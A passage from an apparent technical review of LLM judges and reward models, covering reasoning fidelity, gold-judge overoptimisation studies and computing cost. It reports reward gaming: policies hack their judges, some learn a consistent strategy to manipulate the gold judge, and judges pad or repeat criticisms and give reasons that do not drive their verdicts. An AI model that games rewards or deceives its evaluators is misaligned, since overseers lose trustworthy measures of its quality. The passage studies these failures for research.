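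Stronger models generally did better. GPT-5's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 11.7 per cent with extended reasoning and 20.5 per cent without. Lai and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning reduces spurious correctness, and most of their comparisons support this, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was higher with reasoning on all three of their benchmarks.

The paper claims that fidelity predicts how good a policy becomes when a judge supplies its reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as the policy with different judges and tested it on mathematics, science, code, instruction-following and general chat. The policy improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but with RRM-32B its test scores collapsed while the reward kept rising. Across all the judges, policy quality had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with fidelity, and the other two benchmarks showed similar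 gaps.

Much of this gap comes from one judge. The correlations appear to cover seven judges, including RRM-32B. The paper lists the policy scores for the other six, and over those six the picture is less dramatic:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
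| PPE preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity remains the better predictor on every benchmark, but six judges are too few to say by how much, and all six are versions of Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. RRM-32B did fail as its fidelity score would suggest, but it also differs from the others in its base model and training, either of which could have caused the collapse.

### What training on labels does to the reasons

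If the argument is right, a judge's reasons should get worse, or at least not improve, as it learns from labels alone. Three of the studies measured this. In the table, higher rationale consistency and lower spurious correctness are better. The rows use different reference reasons, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Judge and measure | Before | After training on labels | After training on labels and reasons |
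|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-8B (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Spurious correctness, RightDiff (Chen and colleagues) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

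Label-only training made the reasons worse in four of the five rows. The exception was the smaller Qwen3 judge, whose rate hardly changed on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points on the other benchmarks.

The rationale consistency study gives the most detail about what goes wrong. Before training, the judge cited specific evidence from the responses in 93.6 per cent of its reasons. After training on labels alone, it did so in 45.4 per cent. In the rest, it either named a criterion without locating a fault, as in "the code has a logical error", or made a general remark such as "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to label common flaws in each reason. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent, and the share concerned only with style rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Throughout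 training, however, this judge earned almost the same reward for its verdicts as one that was also learning from reasons, so a developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

In *RightDiff*, from November 2026, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a judge that must list the differences between two responses before it writes any criteria. The judge had first learned this procedure by imitating a larger model. After another 200 steps of training on labels alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost unchanged, at 75.1 per cent, up from 74.5, but the share of reference differences it found had fallen from 68.3 to 54.1 per cent.

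Some of that fall may reflect shorter lists. In a related test, the judge named 2.5 differences per pair after label-only training, down from 3.2. A drop of that size could lower recall by about a fifth, which is roughly how much it fell. A shorter list is not necessarily worse if the missing items were unimportant. But the judge's accuracy also fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent on RM-Bench, where the worse response often has the more attractive style, while its RewardBench score rose from 84.2 to 85.4. Both changes would be expected if the judge had come to rely more on surface features.

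### Rewarding the reasons as well

All four groups respond by adding reasons to the reward. In the rationale consistency study, the reward for a judgement is

(average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not)

Average precision gives a judge more credit when the reasons near the top of its list match human points. For each reason that matches, it calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 1.67 / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. If the judge's verdict is wrong, it scores 0 in either case.

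This also lets GRPO learn from pairs where every sampled verdict is right, because the reward still differs between good judgements and empty ones.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with each reward and kept everything else the same.

| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
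| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These results support the argument, because training on the same pairs produced a better judge when it also learned from people's reasons. For the larger model, the improvement was greatest in code and absent in mathematics. The researchers suggest that training on labels alone had not taught the judge a reliable idea of what makes code correct, and that the annotators' comments on code could supply one.

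The gains elsewhere were smaller. In their work on natural-language feedback, Wang and colleagues give a correct verdict a reward of 1 and add a bonus if the judge's main criticisms sufficiently match the human ones. Removing the bonus lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's score on all seven benchmarks. They report averages of 64.8 per cent with the bonus and 61.6 without it, but the seven scores they list with the bonus average 63.4, so the gain is a little under two points.

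Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the rationale pass. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 92.0 per cent with this reward and 88.1 per cent with label-only training, but there was little or no difference on the other two benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, spurious correctness fell on all three benchmarks but accuracy changed by less than a point, so better reasons don't always produce better verdicts.

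Judges also learn to exploit rewards for the reasons they give. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of human criticisms that a judge found, it learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell. They switched to a measure that also penalises criticisms that match no human one, but after long training the judge began repeating the same criticism, so they instructed the scoring model to check for repetition. Chen and colleagues count only as many of the judge's claims as there are items in the reference list. Without that limit, their judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

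### Who writes the reference reasons

This kind of reward depends on the reference reasons, which people wrote in only some of these studies. The two teams led by Wang started from the comments of HelpSteer3 annotators, but even those comments reflect one reading of the request. In the "Tips" example, the prompt doesn't specify whether the limit of 100 applies to characters or words. The annotators assumed characters, but response A would have met a limit of 100 words. A judge that interpreted the limit as 100 words would lose credit for a defensible reading.

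Human-written reasons are also scarce. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the judge's reasons only on pairs that came with human critiques, and the judge did worse than when its reasons were not rewarded. They attribute this to the inconsistency between the rewards for pairs with critiques and pairs without. Their auxiliary model, which predicts how well a critique would match a human one, solved the problem, but only if they kept retraining it as the judge's writing changed.

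Gemini 3 Pro produced the reference reasons in *R-Align*. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into a single rationale. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, which have only labels, it was given the label and wrote a justification for it. Mahan and colleagues had poor results when they trained a judge to imitate such justifications, and the same concern applies here. When Gemini 3 Pro judged the PPE pairs itself, it agreed with the label only 62.7 per cent of the time, so for more than a third of those pairs it had justified a label that differed from its own verdict.

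Gemini 3 Pro also checked whether each judge's rationale matched the reference. Its rate of spurious correctness on PPE was 1.6 per cent, and the next lowest was GPT-5's, at 6.9 per cent. A model that marks rationales against its own explanations will probably rate its own reasoning as sound. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference may have several valid justifications. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models largely agree with the reference, but strong models may share ways of explaining preferences that differ from people's.

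Chen and colleagues took more care to avoid justifications written after the fact. They did not show the label to the model that produced their training references. The model first listed the differences between the responses, then wrote criteria from that list without access to the responses, and the researchers discarded any evaluation whose verdict disagreed with the label. But Qwen models wrote the references and scored the matches during training, and the judge was also a Qwen model. For their test on HelpSteer3, a Qwen model took the pairs on which annotators agreed and rewrote them as lists of differences. The recall figures therefore measure agreement with a model's reconstruction of what people thought.

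All four studies use a language model to score the match, and the checks on this step are small. In a check of 53 cases in *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro's scores agreed closely with people's, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed and false matches) of 0.90. In the rationale consistency study, replacing the scoring model with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the results, but this doesn't show that either model's scores agree with people's. The ranking of judges also stayed similar on 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators.

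Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and tried several ways of having a model do the same. GPT-5 mini was right about 49 per cent of them when it assessed each critique directly, and 86 per cent when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73 to 92 per cent. The sample is tiny, but the size of the gap suggests that these models are much better at comparing reasons than at judging whether a reason is sound. A developer who wants to reward good reasons still needs a human critique for the model to compare against.

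### Whether the reasons cause the verdict

A judge can reach its verdict without using the reasoning it states, so its reasons could match every point in the human rationale even if it chose the winning response for its length. This would count as sound reasoning under both rationale consistency and spurious correctness. These measures could also make the opposite error, because a judge may weigh the right considerations but describe them badly.

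Wang and colleagues show that a judge can score well on benchmarks even when its reasons sometimes contradict its verdict. They added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. Under this rule, a judgement with half marks for its reasons and the wrong verdict still earns 0.4, where multiplication would give it nothing. The resulting judge scored 87.8 per cent on RM-Bench and 83.1 per cent on JudgeBench, slightly higher than the judge trained on the multiplied reward. But its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent for the judge trained on the multiplied reward. When they rewarded only the reasons, the rate was 7.8 per cent.

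In those contradictory cases, the stated reasons can't have determined the verdict. Yet the judge was the most accurate of the five variants the researchers compared, so a judge can be accurate even when its stated reasons don't affect its verdicts. The low rate under multiplication suggests that the judge is coherent, but not that its reasons cause its verdicts, because a judge that decides first and then writes reasons to fit would also be consistent. The researchers suspect that label-only training produces this behaviour, and the rise in one-sided praise fits that explanation.

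A more direct test would change the judge's reasons while keeping the responses the same, which means changing z and holding x fixed in the hidden-variable formula. A researcher could stop the judge before its verdict, delete or reverse the decisive criticism, and let the judge finish. If the verdict stayed the same, the original criticism was not necessary for it. If the verdict changed, that would show that the judge uses what it has written, but not that its original reasons were true.

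Some evidence suggests that better reasons are useful whether or not they cause the verdict. Wang and colleagues selected two responses to each prompt and had two judges criticise them, one trained with human critiques and the other on labels alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new response, under instructions to make only the changes the critiques called for. On a coding test, the new responses were correct 87.2 per cent of the time with the first judge's critiques and 82.3 per cent with the second's. On mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 per cent. The comparison did not use a reference list, so imitating the phrasing of human reviewers could have helped the first judge only if its criticisms also helped to fix the responses.

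Using only preference labels, Lee and colleagues trained the hybrid LatentRM to write reasoning that helps its scorer. This weakens the claim that such labels contain too little information to teach a judge useful reasoning. However, the reasoning doesn't have to be true, since a shortcut stated in words could also help the scorer predict the labels.

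## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of reward

Training is a harder test of a reward model than a ranking benchmark, because the benchmark's responses are fixed, while a policy in training keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model ranks almost all responses sensibly but gives far too high a score to one bad response in every thousand. In a benchmark of 500 pairs, this fault would typically cause about one wrong answer. Best-of-N selection would pick an overrated response about 1 per cent of the time with ten candidates, but 63 per cent of the time with 1,000. Reinforcement learning is riskier still, because each update makes the overrated kind of response more common, and the next update starts from that higher rate.

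*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that when DPO trains a policy on a judge's verdicts, the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore change a policy in different ways. Random errors should largely cancel out over many prompts, but errors that all favour the same feature add up.

### A stronger judge in place of people

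Researchers have to measure true quality throughout a run to find out when training goes wrong, but asking people at every step would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the scores of a "gold" reward model, a scalar model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

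The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d × (α − β ln d).

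The fall in the gold score suggests that the small model's errors become systematic on the kinds of responses the policy moves towards. If the small model's score were true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, choosing high-scoring responses would still choose better ones on average. With equal variances, the gold score would rise half as fast as the small model's score and would never drop.

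Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, but did not raise the gold score it reached at a given distance from that model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to ask how much improvement a given number of pairwise labels can support. Their theory treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so a policy that knows nothing else about quality can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected best of n draws grows only as the square root of ln n, which gives a limit on the gain of roughly

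σ × √(2 × min(K, ln M))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Extra divergence is wasted, or harmful, once K exceeds ln M. If the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of ln M, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40 per cent.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain, but curves proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

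These results partly support the complaint that pairwise labels contain too little information, since each doubling of the data brings a smaller improvement. But the theoretical limit assumes that a model learns about quality only from the comparisons. A judge with a prior concept of accuracy could exceed that limit, and so could a pretrained scalar model. Aouad and colleagues tested only scalar models and did not run reinforcement learning.

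### Judges that copy the gold judge's reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale, March 2026) is the most thorough use of the gold-judge design on LLM judges. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning the researchers could read. The gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples.

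The researchers trained two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Most of what distinguished the reasoning judges came from imitation, because GRPO mainly fixed faulty output. It cut the share of malformed judgements, such as those in which the judge repeated itself without stopping, from 5–10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

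Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score, but did not prevent the collapse. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy hacked the reward at all four strengths of drift penalty tested.

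The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also eventually got near-maximum scores from their own judges, but their gold scores kept rising. With the smallest reasoning judge, gold scores peaked higher than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then fell.

### Agreement and outcome

The researchers varied the judges in several ways to find out what made the difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

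| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 89.3 | High gold scores |

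Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of training results. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but only training against the smaller judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly.

Judges that learned to reason from scores alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, failed in the same way as the non-reasoning judges. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training led to almost the same agreement, 85.1 and 85.9. This fits the finding in *R-Align* that a judge whose reasons were often wrong led to a collapsed policy. The scores were not enough even though they carried more information than pairwise labels do, since a choice among ten scores can hold up to 3.3 bits.

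The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. They raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and of a trained one from 87.8 to 89.7. Stating the standard in the input had helped judges rank responses in other experiments, but here it did not stop policies trained against the judges from learning to hack the reward.

Training the judge on longer reasoning produced better policies. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, and the high-effort judge's were better still on average. Starting from a model that could already reason was not enough without this training. When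 the original Qwen3 4B served as the reasoning judge, its scores for the policies rose rapidly, but the gold judge's scores rose only slightly.

With judges that compare two responses, it was also only the policy trained against the reasoning judge that did well under the gold judge. Each response was compared with the others to the same prompt, and its reward was the share of them it beat. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8 per cent of the time, and the non-reasoning judge 90.0 per cent.

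### What the gold judge was rewarding

The researchers read the outputs of the highest-scoring policies and found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. In more than 100 examples from one policy, the high scores came from a consistent strategy for manipulating the judge. The judge's instructions already included a warning about such attempts, and the strategy still worked after several further revisions to them.

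The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also did well with another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2. The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge came within two points of OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

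This changes what the table means. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge found weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, so its gold score fell. When the training judge had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, the policy found weaknesses common to both judges, and its gold score rose. Copying may have made the small judges better, or given them the gold judge's blind spots. The timing suggests the second effect was large. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

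The reasoning judges probably blocked some easier ways of cheating. The policies trained against them kept their gold scores from collapsing, while the other policies' scores collapsed. The slow early gains may have been real improvements, but the experiment can't show how large any improvement was, because the policies learned to manipulate its only measure of quality.

It also bears only indirectly on scalar reward models, because the non-reasoning judges were language models that learned to write a score as text. They had no scalar output layer and did not use the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy's reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. These judges resemble the one-word generative models more than scalar ones.

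### The opposite result in creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported that training a model against a reasoning judge usually gave worse results than training it against a judge that didn't reason. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes, and it matched the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. It then relabelled a similar number of pairs, which were used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

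Half of these judges learned to answer with a single letter. The others learned to reason through GRPO training that rewarded only correct verdicts, with no example reasoning to copy. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than the single-letter judges did.

The researchers trained the policies with an online form of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the pairs where the two verdicts did not cancel out. The gold judge then compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, a scale on which the same difference in rating always corresponds to the same chance of winning.

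The policy trained with the one-letter judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, all except the one with the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters). Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, so the gold judge would choose its stories about 67 per cent of the time. Five of the leads were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the comparisons, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

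The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one comparison with 4-billion-parameter models, the gold rating of the policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the end, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a higher gold rating, 542.

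Training against a judge could produce a worse policy even as the judge became more accurate. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but training against the earlier version produced the better policy. Other studies found that judges' reasons get worse when the judges learn from labels alone. This could explain the result, but Raychev and colleagues did not examine the reasons.

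Peak gold ratings rose from under 400 with the strongest penalty for drift to 1,122 with the weakest, though not at every step in between. Neither Gao and colleagues nor the Meta and Yale researchers found that a stronger penalty led to better policies, so the penalty seems a weak defence against a flawed judge, at least in these settings.

The gold judge in this experiment also has problems. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a one-letter judge of the same size reached its peak rating, 94 per cent of its stories began with the same line. A reader of several such stories would surely object, but a judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect the repetition. When a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the one-letter judges' policies in 42 cases, which shows no clear preference.

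### Why the two experiments disagree

In each experiment, the judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the highest-scoring policies. These were the judges that had copied its reasoning when the gold judge reasoned, and the one-letter judges when it answered with one letter. Raychev and colleagues suspect that on unfamiliar responses, trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, and that the gold judge and the one-letter judges may share more of those preferences, but they did not test this.

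In both studies, judges that learned to reason from labels alone matched the gold judge well on fixed data. In one study, however, training a model against them led to reward hacking, just as it did with non-reasoning judges. In the other, models trained against them were usually slightly worse than models trained against one-letter judges. Neither experiment suggests that learning to reason from labels alone makes a judge a safer target for optimisation.

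### A comparison with a scalar model

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B policies against a true Bradley-Terry model and against a reasoning judge. The Bradley-Terry model was Skywork-V2, a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge was a version of J1 built on Qwen3 32B. The policy did better with the judge's rewards, both on five mathematics benchmarks and in open-ended tasks.

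The mathematics results avoid the main weakness of the gold-judge experiments, because a policy can't raise its score on a problem with a known answer by manipulating a judge. They are also some evidence against the conclusion about labels, since the judge was rewarded for correct verdicts rather than trained to copy judgements. But the judge was four times the size of the scalar model and learned from different data, so its advantage may have little to do with reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the judge had to be considerably stronger than the policy for training to work well.

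They also addressed the shift in test data by training judges on responses from the policy that the judge would later reward. Policies trained with these judges were better than those trained with judges that had learned from other models' responses, or with gpt-oss-120b as a prompted judge. A developer could also train a scalar model on the policy's own responses.

Another of their experiments shows that training against a fairly accurate grader can make a model worse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on difficult mathematics and physics problems, using different models to check its answers against a reference solution, which a reward model normally doesn't have. With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the policy's average test score rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With a much smaller model trained specifically to check answers, the score fell to 9.5. On a set of disputed answers, the small checker had agreed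 with people 83 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95 per cent.

In Lee and colleagues' better-matched comparison, the policy trained with LatentRM also beat the one trained with a scalar model, though after only 100 steps.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

*RRC*, from August 2026, offers a different explanation for why a judge that ranks well may train a policy badly. The paper examines why a reasoning judge lost most of its ranking advantage over a scalar model in reinforcement learning. Both learned from the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs, but the judge also learned from the annotators' written reasons.

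The judge's score for a response was the probability it gave to that response beating a reference. The researchers identify two problems with this. First, a judge is nearly certain of its verdict after writing out its reasoning, so the probability is almost always close to 0 or 1. Second, when the probability falls in between, it reflects the judge's confidence as well as the size of the difference in quality, and a judge may be completely certain that one response is only slightly better.

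Suppose the policy writes eight responses of steadily increasing quality, and the reference falls in the middle. The four better responses get a reward of about 1 and the other four about 0. GRPO then gives each of the top four an advantage of +1, so it reinforces the best response no more than the fourth best.

The remedy is to use the judge only for comparisons and to build the reward from the results. In the first version, the judge compares every pair of the eight responses, and each response's reward is its number of wins. The best gets 7 and the worst 0, which gives advantages of +1.53 for the best response and +0.22 for the fourth best. If the verdicts contradict one another, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the ranking that conflicts with the fewest verdicts.

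In the second version, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, and the reward is the number of references the response beats. The references come from a separate policy that doesn't change, so the standard stays the same throughout training.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, with reward models of the same size. The policy reasoned before answering. The first two benchmarks use LLM judges, and MATH-500 has known answers.

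| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge, probability of verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge without reasoning, probability of verdict | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Judge, wins against other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against fixed references | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
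| Judge, wins against fixed references, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

When used as a scorer, the reasoning judge did slightly better than the scalar model on one of these benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. With rewards based on wins, it led on all three by 4 to 10 points. The improvement on MATH-500 is especially useful evidence because deceiving a judge would not raise that score. Adding votes or references generally improved performance, but with diminishing gains, and at 256 references performance levelled off or fell slightly.

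Counting wins discards information about how much better one response is than another. Among eight responses in a consistent order, the best always gets 7 wins and the next best 6, however large the gap in quality between them. A scalar model does express the size of the gap, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee that the size is accurate. Comparing responses with fixed references partly solves this problem, because several references will usually fall between two responses of very different quality.

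The main results also don't include a policy rewarded by the rank of the scalar model's scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from rewarding by rank, which a developer could do with either kind of model, and part from the judge's better ranking. That better ranking can't be attributed to reasoning alone, since only the judge learned from the annotators' reasons.

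## Whether written reasoning is worth its computing cost

A reasoning judge uses more computing per verdict than a scalar model, which alone might explain why it sometimes ranks responses better. A developer could use the same computing to run a larger scalar model or to generate more responses to choose from. A fair comparison therefore holds the total computing fixed, but few published ones do. Mahan and colleagues, for instance, let their judge write 32 judgements per pair.

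### What a verdict costs

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A scalar model needs eight forward passes, one per response. A judge that scores responses separately writes eight judgements, and a judge that compares every pair writes 28, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders. At 900 tokens per judgement, 28 comparisons take about 25,000 tokens for one prompt. A hybrid such as LatentRM has to write its reasoning and then make a scoring pass.

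Estimates of how much more computing written reasoning takes vary widely, partly because researchers counted different things. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists one generative model that took five times as long as a scalar one, and another that wrote about 900 tokens where a competing model wrote one. A network reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. In the tests of Fast-Slow Thinking RM, a RewardBench comparison was about 600 tokens long. A judge that reads those 600 tokens and writes 900 more processes two and a half times as many tokens as one that just reads, but takes far longer. Wu and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter judge at 0.12 seconds for a one-letter verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one.

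### Scoring one response at a time

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to cut the number of pairwise comparisons. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on pairwise labels to write a critique of a single response and score it from 0 to 10. Its lay summary gives the example of 100 candidates, which need nearly 5,000 pairwise comparisons but only 100 separate scores.

For each labelled pair, the judge writes four critiques with scores for the preferred response and four for the rejected one. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average and −1 if not. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average and −1 if not. Suppose the preferred response gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected one 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5, so the preferred response's 5 and the rejected response's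 7 each earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1. GRPO then compares rewards within each group of four. When the annotators had marked a preference as strong, the researchers also required the score to be at least a full point above or below the other response's average, depending on which response was being scored.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6 per cent, IRPM 77.1 and a judge that compares pairs 77.7. IRPM and the Bradley-Terry model both read one response at a time, so the 5.5-point gap between them can't come from seeing the responses side by side. The critique doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, because training an 8-billion-parameter version to give only a score lowered its average by just 2.4 points, from 74.0 to 71.6.

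They also measured the time each design took, using the same base model and hardware.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total | Reward computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1, comparing pairs | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |

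These ratios are much smaller than 900 to 1 because the policy has to write its responses whichever reward model scores them. That stage took only about a quarter longer with IRPM than with the Bradley-Terry model. Most of IRPM's extra computation came from training the judge, which a developer can reuse for several policies.

Averaging eight written scores per response also helps IRPM, raising the 32-billion-parameter model's result over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent. Some of that gain comes from breaking ties, where both responses get the same score and the model is credited with half a correct answer. Ties fell from 8.2 per cent of pairs with a single score per response to 0.5 per cent with eight. A scalar model rarely produces ties, since its scores aren't limited to a few round numbers.

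### The same budget for solving and checking

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing a final answer with total computing held fixed. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote up to 128 solutions to each problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The budget covered both writing and checking the solutions, so a method that used less computing for checks could use more solutions.

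The scalar checker had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions. The written checker, Heimdall, was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both methods also took account of how many solutions reached each answer. For the scalar checker, one version gives each answer a value of

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions and n is the number that reached that answer. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and an answer that appears 15 times loses 0.11, so a rare answer needs a much higher score to win.

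The table shows the accuracy of each way of choosing among 32 solutions without a written check. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest scalar score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Scalar score with penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

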